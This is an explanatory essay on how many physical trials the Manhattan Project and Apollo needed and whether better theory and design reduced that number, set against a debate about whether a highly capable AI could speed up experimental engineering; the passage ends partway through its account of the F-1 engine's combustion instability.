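# How many physical trials major engineering projects needed, and whether better design reduced the number

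## What counts as a trial, and why the number matters for AI

Engineers physically test new machines, drugs and chips because calculations leave out some of what happens in use. Some projects have needed far more testing than others. Some complete systems, including the first atomic bomb, worked on the first try, while others failed repeatedly before they worked. This variation matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI that designs far better than people might need fewer physical trials, or it might only think faster between them.

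The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that experiments on cells or particles take calendar time however clever the experimenter is (*Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a more intelligent experimenter learns more from each experiment and runs more of them at once (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a mixture of the two that varies by field. Past engineering projects are evidence on one part of this dispute, which is whether people with better theory, better simulations or more careful designs needed fewer trials.

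### Counting trials

A full-system trial is a test or first use of the complete system under conditions close to real use, such as the first flight of a rocket. A component test is a physical test of a part, a subsystem or a model before anyone tries the complete system, such as firing a rocket engine on a stand or putting a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel. A project has a first-attempt success if its first full-system trial meets the main goal that the builders stated beforehand. Without a goal stated beforehand, the builders could call a failed trial a success by saying afterwards that they only wanted data.

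An iteration is one round of designing, building, testing and changing the design based on the result. Cycle time is the calendar time one iteration takes. Trials are sequential when each depends on the result of the one before, so they cannot run at the same time. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, count tests as parallel if they follow a plan fixed in advance and as serial if they use earlier results.

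One of their examples, a door lock, also shows how much a count depends on its unit. Suppose a manufacturer goes through five versions of the barrel (the part that the key turns), makes eight copies of each version, and turns the key 100 times in every copy. It then fits the complete lock to a front door, and the lock works. The sales department can truthfully claim that the lock worked on the first try, while an engineer can just as truthfully report five iterations, 40 prototypes or 4,000 component tests.

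The count also depends on when a project is considered to have begun. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare the American Delta rocket with Thor, which engineers developed it from. Thor failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so Delta started without most of those faults. Counting Delta's trials from its own first flight leaves out the Thor failures that made its early record possible.

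Component tests cannot fully replace full-system trials, because some faults lie in how parts affect one another. Benjamin and colleagues give the two Space Shuttle disasters as examples. Hot gas escaping past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters reached the external fuel tank, and a piece of insulating foam from Columbia's tank punctured the wing. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such faults. Full-system trials can reveal them, but running enough trials to prove that the risk is low usually costs too much.

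The predictive validity of a model or early test is how well its result predicts the result in real use. In a chapter on testing military equipment, the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, warn that laboratory tests can show much longer running times between failures than later field tests. A system that engineers have tested and repaired in the cold may even do worse in its next test if that test is in the heat.

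Designers guard against such surprises with design margin, which is spare capacity that keeps the system working if a prediction is wrong. In an army planning example from the same chapter, the system must average 65 hours between failures. The planners aim for 90 hours in development tests and expect to lose a tenth of that under operational conditions, which would still leave 81. Margin can reduce the number of trials a project needs, because with enough of it a prediction doesn't have to be exact.

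### A model of calendar time

If trials are sequential, a simple formula gives the length of a project:

calendar time = number of sequential rounds × (thinking time + building and testing time)

Thinking time here includes design and the analysis of results. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and ten weeks of building and testing.

| Case | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
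|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 + 10 | 120 |
| Instant thinking | 10 | 0 + 10 | 100 |
| Half as many rounds | 5 | 2 + 10 | 60 |
| Both | 5 | 0 + 10 | 50 |

If each of ten rounds takes two weeks of thinking and ten of building and testing, instant thinking saves a sixth of the 120 weeks. Better thinking that halves the number of rounds saves half. Instant thinking saves more when thinking takes up more of each round, so with ten weeks of thinking and two of building and testing, it would cut the 120 weeks to 20. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that the remaining steps limit the gain, and gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

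So the number of rounds is the more important unknown when building and testing are slow. But that number is an input to the formula, which also leaves out parallel trials, faster building and differences in how much engineers learn from each trial.

Loch and colleagues model the choice between parallel and sequential testing. Suppose there are 100 candidate designs, all equally likely to be the right one, and a test that identifies the right one without error. Testing one design at a time takes an average of 50.5 tests and 50.5 rounds. Testing them all at once takes 100 tests and one round. If the delay from each round costs as much as ten tests, the cheapest plan by their formula is to test batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10, stopping when the right design is found. This takes an average of 65 tests and two rounds. Including delay, the three plans cost as much as 555.5, 110 and 85 tests respectively.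 The plan with the fewest tests is the slowest and most expensive, so a low number of trials doesn't show that a project was fast or efficient.

Faster building, by contrast, favors running tests one at a time. When a prototype takes hours instead of weeks to build, designers lose little time by waiting for each result and using it to choose the next test.

In this model, intelligence affects the number of tests through what the designer believes before the first one. An engineer who could rule out 90 of the 100 candidates by reasoning alone would need an average of 5.5 tests, run one at a time, instead of 50.5. People disagree about whether reasoning alone can do that, and the answer probably depends on how good the available theory is.

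A test is less informative when its predictive validity is low. Suppose a candidate has a 10 percent chance of being the right one, and the test gives the correct answer 80 percent of the time, for good and bad candidates alike. A favourable result raises the chance to only 31 percent. If the test were correct 95 percent of the time, the chance would rise to 68 percent. A better test can therefore reduce the number of rounds needed even if design does not improve.

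### What a few successes prove

A first-attempt success is weaker evidence of a system's reliability than people tend to assume. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

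After a single success, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent, because a system that fails 19 times out of 20 still works on its first trial once in 20. Ten successes without a failure lower the bound to 26 percent, and 100 lower it to 3 percent. For a large number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves it for samples above 30. By the same calculation, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than one time in ten takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it fails less than one time in a hundred takes 299.

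These bounds use only the trial results. Engineers usually also have evidence from component tests and from earlier systems of the same kind. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) for including such knowledge in the calculation as a prior probability. They warn that bounds meant to be cautious can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

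Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, do something like this for a hypothetical new rocket. They estimate a 13.4 percent chance of failure on the first flight, based on how engines, separation systems and other parts performed on the early flights of American rockets. The estimate falls to 7.0 percent after one success and 1.3 percent after ten. These are best estimates, not upper bounds, so the 1.3 percent does not contradict the 26 percent above. The figures match a standard rule that counts the historical record as about one flight, which is why a single success nearly halves the estimate. If the record were given more weight, the estimate would fall less.

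### Reliability growth

The formulas for repeated trials assume that the system stays the same, but during development engineers usually change it to repair the faults that trials expose. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth. The National Academies describe the usual procedure as "test, analyze, and fix." Engineers test the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design, and test again to see whether the change worked and whether it introduced a new fault.

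Early trials tend to bring the largest gains because the faults that cause failures most often are also the most likely to show up first. In the model that the US Department of Defense uses most, the failure rate falls as a power of total testing time. If the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of testing time, for example, going from 100 to 400 hours halves it, and halving it again takes until hour 1,600. Benjamin and colleagues found that gains also slowed in four families of space vehicle, where the risk of loss typically halved after about 40 flights.

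Improvement can be less even than their smooth curve suggests. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used knowledge from 30 years of Shuttle flights to estimate how risky each earlier flight had been. The risk of losing the vehicle and crew started at about 1 in 12 and barely improved over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after engineers learned from the accidents where the main dangers were. It rose at least once, when a change in how workers applied the tank's foam led to more debris strikes.

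The Shuttle flew 24 times without such a loss before Challenger. By the formula above, 24 successes leave an upper bound of about 12 percent on the chance of loss per flight. Hamlin's estimate of 1 in 12 (8 percent) is within that crude bound. Analysts who predicted the risk from models of the vehicle gave figures from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, and the most optimistic of them missed the danger. Hamlin's estimate was made in hindsight, but the case makes it hard to treat a run of successes as reliability growth when nobody has found and fixed anything.

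Reliability growth can also begin before any physical test, if analysts find faults on paper. Cross and Vesely account for this by crediting a development programme with flights it has not made. A programme that finds and corrects every hidden fault before its first launch would get credit for ten flights, and its estimated first-flight risk would drop from 13.4 to 1.3 percent. In their worked example, which gives credit only for parts that had already flown on other rockets, the risk drops to about 9 percent. The ten-flight credit is an estimating rule, not a measured effect of careful design, and the smaller credit rests on earlier physical trials.

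### Which projects people remember

Lists of famous projects are a poor sample of all projects. In a hypothetical set of 40 projects, ten work the first time, 15 work after several failures, and 15 fail a few times and lose their funding. Histories of the 25 that worked would show a first-attempt success rate of 40 percent, when the true rate is 25 percent. They would also understate the number of trials such projects need, because they would leave out the cancelled ones, and nobody knows how many more trials those would have taken.

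Even a careful dataset can have the same selection effect. Cross and Vesely include only developers with at least five successful launches. That is reasonable for estimating the risk of a rocket from an established builder, but it leaves out companies that ran out of money after their first failures, so their data is little help in estimating the risk for newcomers.

The remedy is to count every attempt in a class, successful or not. Benjamin and colleagues cite such a count for space launches, in which about 9 percent of attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999 failed (390 of 4,378). The count still leaves out rockets that their builders cancelled before the first launch.

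## The Manhattan Project: two bomb designs that worked the first time

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, developed two designs at its weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. In the uranium weapon, Little Boy, a gun mechanism shot one piece of uranium at another to bring together enough for a nuclear chain reaction. In the plutonium weapon, Fat Man, conventional explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until the reaction started, a method called implosion. The laboratory tested the plutonium design once, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity, and it worked. The laboratory never ran a full test of the uranium design before the United States dropped that weapon on Hiroshima on 6 August. The uranium weapon worked, as did the plutonium weapon the United States dropped on Nagasaki three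 days later.

Both designs count as first-attempt successes. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy (2020), that in May 1944 the project set a minimum explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT. Both weapons exceeded it more than tenfold. The physicists relied on a great deal of physical testing as well as calculation. Nearly all of the testing was on parts and models, with only one full test before Hiroshima.

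### The plutonium gun

Los Alamos originally planned to use the gun mechanism for both uranium and plutonium, because it looked simpler and more certain. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that atoms of one isotope, plutonium-240, split spontaneously often enough to start the chain reaction before the two pieces of the plutonium version, known as Thin Man, had fully come together. Further results had confirmed this by July, and Los Alamos abandoned Thin Man (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

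Earlier measurements had not revealed the problem because they used tiny samples of plutonium made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Plutonium from a reactor contains more of the isotope that caused the problem, and only reactors could make enough plutonium for a weapon. The early samples were therefore poor predictors of how reactor plutonium would behave.

By then the project had invested a billion dollars in making plutonium (Seyl, 2025, *Engineering against the clock*), and only an implosion bomb could use it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized the staff around implosion in August 1944.

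The plutonium weapon went through at least two designs, so Thin Man, the gun version, counts as an iteration even though it was never detonated and doesn't appear in a count of nuclear explosions. A laboratory measurement ruled it out at a small fraction of the cost of a failed full-system trial.

### Why the laboratory fully tested only one design

Little Boy was used in combat without a full test, but Carr reports that the laboratory had rigorously tested every component. Experiments on how much uranium a chain reaction needs had also confirmed the design. According to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*, the laboratory froze the design in February 1945, when confidence was so high that a full test seemed unnecessary.

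Much less was known about implosion. Oppenheimer later said that it "was not a branch of physics which anyone was very familiar with" (quoted in Grant 2020, *The Trinity test*). Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the Trinity test, gave two reasons for holding it. Most of the laboratory's leaders thought the step from theory and separate experiments to a practical weapon was enormous. They also didn't want the first trial to be over enemy territory, where a failure would lose the advantage of surprise and might let the enemy recover the plutonium.

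After Trinity succeeded, Oppenheimer still trusted Little Boy, the uranium bomb that had never had a full test, more than Fat Man, whose design had just passed one. In a letter written a week after Trinity and quoted by Wellerstein, he advised colleagues to ignore the small chance that Little Boy would perform below its best. He put that chance at about 12 percent for the first Fat Man to be used in combat, not counting the risk that a component would fail.

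Scarce material was another reason to skip the uranium test. According to Wellerstein, monthly production in late 1945 was enough uranium for half a Little Boy and enough plutonium for three Fat Men. A full test of Little Boy would therefore have used two months of uranium production, compared with about ten days of plutonium production for Fat Man. Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022), a review of the memoir by the project's head, General Leslie Groves, attributes the decision to skip the test to the urgency of using the weapon. Because scarcity and urgency both favored skipping the test, it is hard to tell whether confidence in the design would have been enough on its own.

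Plutonium was also scarce when the laboratory began planning Trinity. Groves agreed to the test only on condition that the team could recover the plutonium if the device failed to produce a nuclear explosion. To meet that condition, the project spent $12 million on Jumbo, a steel vessel of more than 200 tons built to contain the blast of the conventional explosives. Oppenheimer dropped Jumbo from the plan in March 1945 because plutonium production had improved, confidence in implosion had grown, and the vessel would have ruined most of the measurements.

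Wellerstein thinks that if the device had produced no nuclear explosion, the laboratory would have run a second test, as it had planned for that case. He estimates that this would have delayed the plutonium weapon by at least a month or so.

### The tests behind Trinity

Carr reports that between late 1944 and the spring of 1945, Los Alamos ran hundreds of experiments on how materials move during an implosion. The work included seven parallel programs, each using a different method of observation, so progress did not depend on any single method.

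Other counts are much larger because they use a different unit. Richard Rhodes reports in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that the project made more than 20,000 usable explosive castings, and that the explosives division performed more than 50,000 machining operations on them. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led the division, recalled using about a ton of high explosive a day in dozens of experimental charges. John McGowan, a physicist and software developer, quotes this passage on Math Blog as evidence that the project needed as much trial and error as other inventions, but on components. However, the castings were parts, and one assembly used many of them, so there were far fewer than 20,000 tests.

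Another figure in circulation is 254, the number of "RaLa" experiments. In these, explosives compressed an ordinary metal that stood in for plutonium, with radioactive lanthanum as a source of radiation. That total overstates the number of tests behind the first bomb, because the experiments ran from September 1944 to March 1962, according to *The Bayo Canyon/radioactive lanthanum (RaLa) program*, a Los Alamos report. Only about ten of those 210 months came before Trinity. At an even pace, about 12 of the experiments would fall in that period, but this is only a rough guide because the wartime pace may have been quite different.

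The team also held two large rehearsals. In one, on 7 May 1945, it exploded a stack of TNT at the Trinity site that weighed 108 tons, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The team used this "100-ton test" to try out the instruments and timing, not the weapon itself. It also added radioactive material to the stack to study how fallout might spread. A stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early, and some of the data was lost. The mishap exposed a fault in the test equipment ten weeks before the nuclear test, when the same kind of fault could have spoiled the measurements.

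The other rehearsal, on 14 July, used a full-scale copy of the Trinity device without plutonium. There weren't enough good explosive castings for both assemblies, so Kistiakowsky spent most of a night repairing faulty ones with a dental drill and molten explosive. The first analysis of the results suggested that the implosion would be too weak to set off a nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, then realized that his colleagues had miscalculated the results, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Age Begins 75 Years Ago*. His corrected calculation indicated that Trinity should work.

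This rehearsal, on the 14th, came too late to change the design. That same morning, the team began hoisting the real device up its tower. Groves had ordered the test for the 16th so that President Truman would know the result when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. A bad rehearsal result could have lowered expectations, but the team had no time for another iteration before Trinity.

### How accurate the predictions were

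The official estimate of Trinity's explosive force is about 21,000 tons of TNT, and Carr cites a newer Los Alamos estimate of 24,800 tons. Bethe's group had forecast about 1,000 tons in the fall of 1944 and about 5,000 tons by the following spring. Individual scientists disagreed even more widely. The physicist Norman Ramsey is said to have bet that the force would be zero, while Kistiakowsky bet a month's salary against ten dollars that his explosives would work.

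The theory was good enough to suggest that the weapon would probably work, but it underestimated the force by a factor of four or more. The military goal was only 1,000 tons, which left plenty of room for error. The underestimate did contribute to the fallout, however. Grant notes that the tower was too short for the actual explosion, which produced a lot of fallout.

One success also left considerable doubt about whether the next weapon would work. In May 1946 Oppenheimer told Truman that bombs of the same model had about one chance in 15 of being duds, even if every component worked. Two implosion weapons had been exploded by then, and both had worked. From those two successes alone, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below 78 percent. Oppenheimer could give a much lower estimate because he also had theory and component tests.

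### Hanford's spare fuel channels

The project's clearest example of design margin comes from the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The first started up in late September 1944. Within a day its power gradually fell to zero, although the operators could find no fault. Some hours later the reactor recovered by itself, and then its power fell again.

The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out from the timing that the cause was xenon-135, which forms as a result of fission and absorbs neutrons very strongly. As xenon built up, it removed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. Half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, so the reactor could restart after a pause.

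Nobody had predicted the shutdown. Smaller reactors in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had already tested the same principle successfully, but at power levels too low for anyone to notice the effect, which became serious at full scale.

The reactor recovered because it had room for extra fuel. The physicists' design had about 1,500 fuel channels, but engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had increased the number to 2,004. They did this partly out of general caution and partly because Wheeler had warned that some product of fission might absorb neutrons. With fuel in the extra channels, the chain reaction had enough neutrons to continue despite the xenon, and the reactor reached its planned power in early 1945. Without those channels, the engineers would probably have had to redesign and rebuild the core.

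If the reactor counts as a separate system, it failed its first full-system trial. The margin in its design limited the delay to a few months and avoided the need for a new reactor. Wheeler had only to identify a general kind of problem, without foreseeing xenon in particular, and DuPont had to be willing to pay for a third more channels. A similar margin couldn't have saved the plutonium gun, because no practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough.

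### Later nuclear tests

If the Manhattan Project had simply been lucky, other countries' first nuclear tests should have failed more often. Most of them worked.

| Country | First test | Explosive force, in thousands of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | about 21 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | about 22 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | about 25 |
| France | February 1960 | about 70 |
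| China | October 1964 | about 22 |
| India | May 1974 | 12 announced; many outside estimates are lower |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | about 40 announced; outside estimates are much lower |
| North Korea | October 2006 | less than 1; about 4 reportedly expected |

Seven of these eight first tests produced a substantial nuclear explosion, but North Korea's fell well short of the reported aim. South Africa built six uranium gun weapons and later dismantled them without a confirmed nuclear test. Its engineers evidently shared Los Alamos's confidence in the gun design, but their weapons don't show whether that confidence was justified.

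The eight tests were not independent trials, and the list leaves out countries that gave up before testing, such as Sweden. The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium design with the help of spies, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Every country after the United States also knew that a bomb was possible. France and China had much less direct help with their designs than the Soviet Union, but their designs worked too.

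Designers had more trouble when they moved away from what they knew. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, used an unusual fuel, and each produced an explosion equal to only about 200 tons of TNT, well below the prediction. In 1954 a much larger Livermore device reached about a tenth of its predicted force. Livermore's new designs failed three times in a row even though its scientists had better computers than Los Alamos had used in 1945 and could draw on the results of dozens of American tests.

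The opposite error occurred at Castle Bravo, a Los Alamos test of a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached about 15 million. They had assumed that one isotope in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. Because of this error, fallout exposed people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. A device can therefore work on the first attempt even when its designers' prediction is dangerously wrong.

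The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Weapon Testing*. Since then it has relied on computer simulation, non-nuclear experiments and inspection of stored weapons to judge whether the stockpile still works. Gibson (2025) writes in *Clouds and craters* that the 928 tests held in Nevada still inform the modern stockpile. For the 75th anniversary of Trinity, researchers re-examined that test with modern tools and computers and produced 46 papers, as Popular Science's *What new insights about our first nuclear test reveal* reports.

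Simulation has therefore replaced further full-system trials in a field where engineers can check their models against more than a thousand earlier trials. This is weaker evidence that simulation could have replaced those earlier trials too, and it doesn't show how well the models would predict a weapon unlike any the United States has exploded.

### Whether the project was a fluke

In an earlier Math Blog article from 2013, McGowan argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to other inventions because its central problem suited calculation unusually well. According to the unclassified reconstructions he relies on, Fat Man had fewer than 20 major parts, while a rocket engine has tens of thousands. Both bombs also had simple, symmetrical shapes, which made the equations much easier to solve on the primitive computers of the 1940s.

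McGowan's other reason is that physicists could test their theory of the chain reaction almost completely without an explosion. They brought together nearly enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a reaction and measured what happened. Two Los Alamos scientists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents during such experiments in 1945 and 1946. But the experiments gave the bomb's designers a component test with high predictive validity, which designers in many other fields lack.

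One reader objected that the implosion calculations were very hard and succeeded because of mathematicians such as John von Neumann. McGowan replied that the laboratory had also set off many explosive assemblies with harmless cores, probably because the calculations weren't accurate enough by themselves. The hundreds of experiments Carr reports support McGowan, as does the large error in the forecast for Trinity. The mathematics still mattered, because the laboratory needed theory to interpret its experiments, as with Bethe's correction two days before Trinity.

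McGowan also suggests that secrecy exaggerated the role of theory. In August 1945 the US government published a history of the project, the Smyth Report, which explained the nuclear physics because much of it was already public. It contained little about chemistry, metallurgy and other practical work that might help a rival country, so readers could easily conclude that the bombs had followed directly from the equations.

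McGowan's argument about luck is weaker. His later article quotes Segrè's remark that the project would have failed if a few unpredictable nuclear properties had differed by a factor of two. But some of those properties did turn out badly, and the project survived. It switched to an alternative design when plutonium-240 ruled out the plutonium gun, and it used spare channels to restart the first Hanford reactor after xenon stopped it.

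In *Assume A Cylindrical Cow* (2013), a MetaFilter forum discussion of McGowan's article, one commenter replied that the Apollo program was just as large and also succeeded. This answers the claim that big projects modeled on the Manhattan Project usually fail, but not McGowan's narrower point that complex systems rarely work in their first full trial. The other countries' first tests are a better reply, because they suggest that early success is common with fission bombs rather than peculiar to one wartime project. They are also consistent with McGowan's view that such bombs are unusually easy to get right.

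In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by about the summer of 1942, so most of the remaining work was engineering. Brain research, by contrast, still lacks much of this kind of basic understanding. On this account, theory can reduce the number of full-system trials if it already covers the main process, but it helps less when a project must discover the theory as it goes.

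McGowan applies his argument to the idea that computers could cause runaway technological progress by amplifying intelligence. He writes that if invention depends mainly on physical trial and error, greater intelligence would not automatically speed it up, except in fields such as electronics where trials are quick and cheap. The Manhattan Project supports only part of this. Los Alamos needed hundreds of physical experiments, but its scientists understood the physics well enough to learn most of what they needed from experiments without a nuclear explosion.

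## Apollo: few flights, thousands of ground tests

NASA landed two astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Their rocket, the Saturn V, had flown only five times before. It weighed more than 6 million pounds at launch and had three stages, which fired in turn. Unlike the first atomic bombs, it had to work repeatedly with people on board, so one successful test would not have been enough. NASA's engineers had expected to need many more flights. They needed fewer partly because they took a risk with the order of testing, and partly because they had already fired the engines thousands of times on the ground.

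### Mueller's all-up decision

In 1963 NASA planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time. The first flight would have a working first stage under two dummy stages, the next would add a working second stage, and later flights would complete the rocket. Wernher von Braun directed the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was developing the rocket, and his team had always worked this way. Many of his engineers had worked with him on the V-2 missile in wartime Germany. They had learned to make only one major change between flights, because a failure is easier to explain when only one thing is new.

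George Mueller took charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight in September 1963 and replaced this plan within two months. *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) told NASA's centers to fly the first Saturn V with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top. Engineers called this "all-up" testing.

Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980) reports that Mueller's plan for all-up testing shocked von Braun's senior staff. Nobody could estimate the chance that a new first stage would fail on its first flight. The second stage worried them too, because its five engines burned liquid hydrogen, a difficult fuel. A failure would destroy a rocket and spacecraft that together cost about $180 million. Mueller answered "So what?" when Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program, showed him a model of the rocket beside one of the Minuteman, a much simpler missile developed with all-up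 testing.

In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun later explained the technical argument that persuaded him. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a dummy stage filled with water would be much shorter than a real stage of the same weight. The test rocket would therefore have the wrong shape and would bend and vibrate differently in flight, making it a poor guide to how the complete rocket would fly. Engineers could fill the dummy with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they might as well fly a working stage that burned it.

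Mueller also pointed out that each partial version would be a new vehicle to design. He expected to lose a stage at some point anyway, so he wanted a chance of getting data on every stage from the first launch. But when he was asked in Air & Space Magazine's 2011 *A&S Interview* what had given him confidence, he began by saying that there was no other way to meet the schedule. President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970, and Congress was pressing NASA to spend less. NASA took the risk of all-up testing under pressure, and Mueller did not claim that better design had made the partial flights unnecessary.

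The number of flights all-up testing saved depends on what it is compared with. Adding the rocket's stages one at a time would have taken four flights to reach the complete vehicle, so all-up testing saved three. Von Braun recalled a much larger saving. He had expected at least ten flights without a crew and a Moon landing on about the 17th, whereas NASA flew two without a crew and landed on the sixth. However, Mueller's memo still listed the seventh Saturn V as the official first flight with a crew, and allowed an earlier one only if two flights succeeded. The rest of the saving therefore came from later decisions about how much risk to accept.

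### What two flights revealed

The first Saturn V, Apollo 4, flew on 9 November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled. Engineers spent much of the delay on faults they had found on the ground. A briefing planned for March 1967 covered 1,200 problems. In June workers took the assembled rocket apart because inspectors had found about 80 weld flaws in a different second stage, and then similar flaws in this rocket's second stage. The countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of one.

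On Apollo 4, all three stages worked, the third stage restarted in orbit, and the spacecraft survived a simulated return from the Moon. NASA had stated these goals beforehand, so the flight was a first-attempt success. Von Braun then admitted to Rudolph that he had never thought such a flawless flight possible on the first try.

Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, showed that one successful flight had not proved the rocket reliable. Late in the first stage's burn, the rocket began to vibrate along its length about five times a second, an effect engineers call pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early. The guidance system adjusted the path and the spacecraft reached orbit, but the third stage's engine did not restart. Von Braun said that NASA could not go to the Moon with three engines out.

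Investigators traced the engine failures to a fuel line that fed the igniter. They tested similar lines on the ground at pressures, flow rates and vibrations beyond what they expected in flight, and the lines survived. Then they pumped liquid hydrogen through eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke in less than 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, air had liquefied around the cold line's flexible section and damped the vibration. Space has no air, so the vibration broke the line in flight. The earlier component tests predicted flight performance poorly because they left out the vacuum.

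The other second-stage engine had stopped because of a different kind of fault. It was healthy, but it mistakenly received the command to close the oxygen valve on the failing engine next to it.

Pogo also came from interactions between parts. The first-stage engines pulsed about 5.5 times a second, and as the tanks emptied, the whole rocket's natural vibration came close to that rate. A stage clamped to a test stand vibrates differently from a complete rocket in flight, so a ground firing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Apollo 4 had shown the same vibration, but too weakly to cause alarm. Engineers fixed the problem by putting pockets of helium in the oxygen lines, which acted as shock absorbers.

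Mueller had required two successful flights before flying a crew, and NASA had only one. It tested both repairs in ground firings in August 1968 and skipped a third uncrewed flight. NASA could replace a flight with ground tests in this case because investigators had found the cause of each fault. Mueller said he spent about four months that summer looking for every way the next flight could fail. In December the third Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8 into orbit around the Moon. The Saturn V flew 13 times, the last in 1973, and Apollo 6 was its only seriously flawed launch.

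### Counting the flights before the landing

The Saturn V was the largest of three related rockets, and it used parts that NASA had already flown on the other two. Its third stage was essentially the upper stage of the smaller Saturn IB. Its flight count should therefore include the earlier rockets' flights, as with Delta and Thor.

| Rocket | Flights before Apollo 11 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
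| Saturn I | 10, from 1961 to 1965 | Clustered engines, at first under dummy upper stages |
| Saturn IB | 5, from 1966 to 1968 | Spacecraft, upper stage and first Apollo crew |
| Saturn V | 5, from 1967 to 1969 | Complete rocket, with crews on the last three |

By this count, Apollo 11 was the 21st flight of the Saturn family. The count leaves out seven launches that tested the crew's escape system, as well as the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practiced docking.

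The lunar module, the craft that landed on the Moon, flew three times before Apollo 11. It flew without a crew on Apollo 5 in January 1968 and with a crew in Earth orbit on Apollo 9 in March 1969. On Apollo 10 in May, two astronauts flew it from lunar orbit down to about 15 kilometers above the surface. NASA had rehearsed almost everything except the final descent, the landing and the takeoff from the Moon, and these worked on the first attempt.

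### Failures on the ground

Ground testing was sometimes dangerous. On 27 January 1967 the first Apollo crew, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft on top of an unfueled Saturn IB when a fire broke out in the cabin, which held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died. NASA later named the mission Apollo 1.

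NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous, because the rocket carried no fuel. Crews in the earlier Mercury and Gemini programs had also sat in pure oxygen on the launch pad without a fire. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because nobody had removed the conditions for a fire. After the accident, NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968. Mueller later said the fire was the only time he really worried about whether NASA would reach the Moon, and that his fear was political rather than technical.

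Ground tests also destroyed complete rocket stages. A test version of the second stage burst in May 1966, and a third stage exploded on its test stand in California a week before the Apollo 1 fire. If either failure had happened in flight, it would probably have destroyed the whole Saturn V.

### The F-1 engine's unstable combustion

The hardest problem in ground testing was the F-1 engine. Five F-1s powered the rocket's first stage, and each burned about 2.6 metric tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The propellants entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a meter across with rings of small holes. Jets from the holes collided, broke into droplets, evaporated and burned.

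This process can become unstable. If the pressure rises slightly in one part of the chamber, the propellants there may burn faster, which raises the pressure further. The result is a wave that sweeps around the chamber and gains energy from the burning. In the F-1, it went around about 500 times a second. In one early design, the pressure swings reached four times the normal chamber pressure. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development, told NASA that the instability could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

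Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, ran 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960. In 20 of them, combustion became unstable without any outside disturbance. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021) reports that on 28 June 1962 an instability blew both fuel lines off a complete engine and destroyed it. Ten more instabilities followed, two of which destroyed engines. NASA had no other engine that could take the Saturn V to the Moon.

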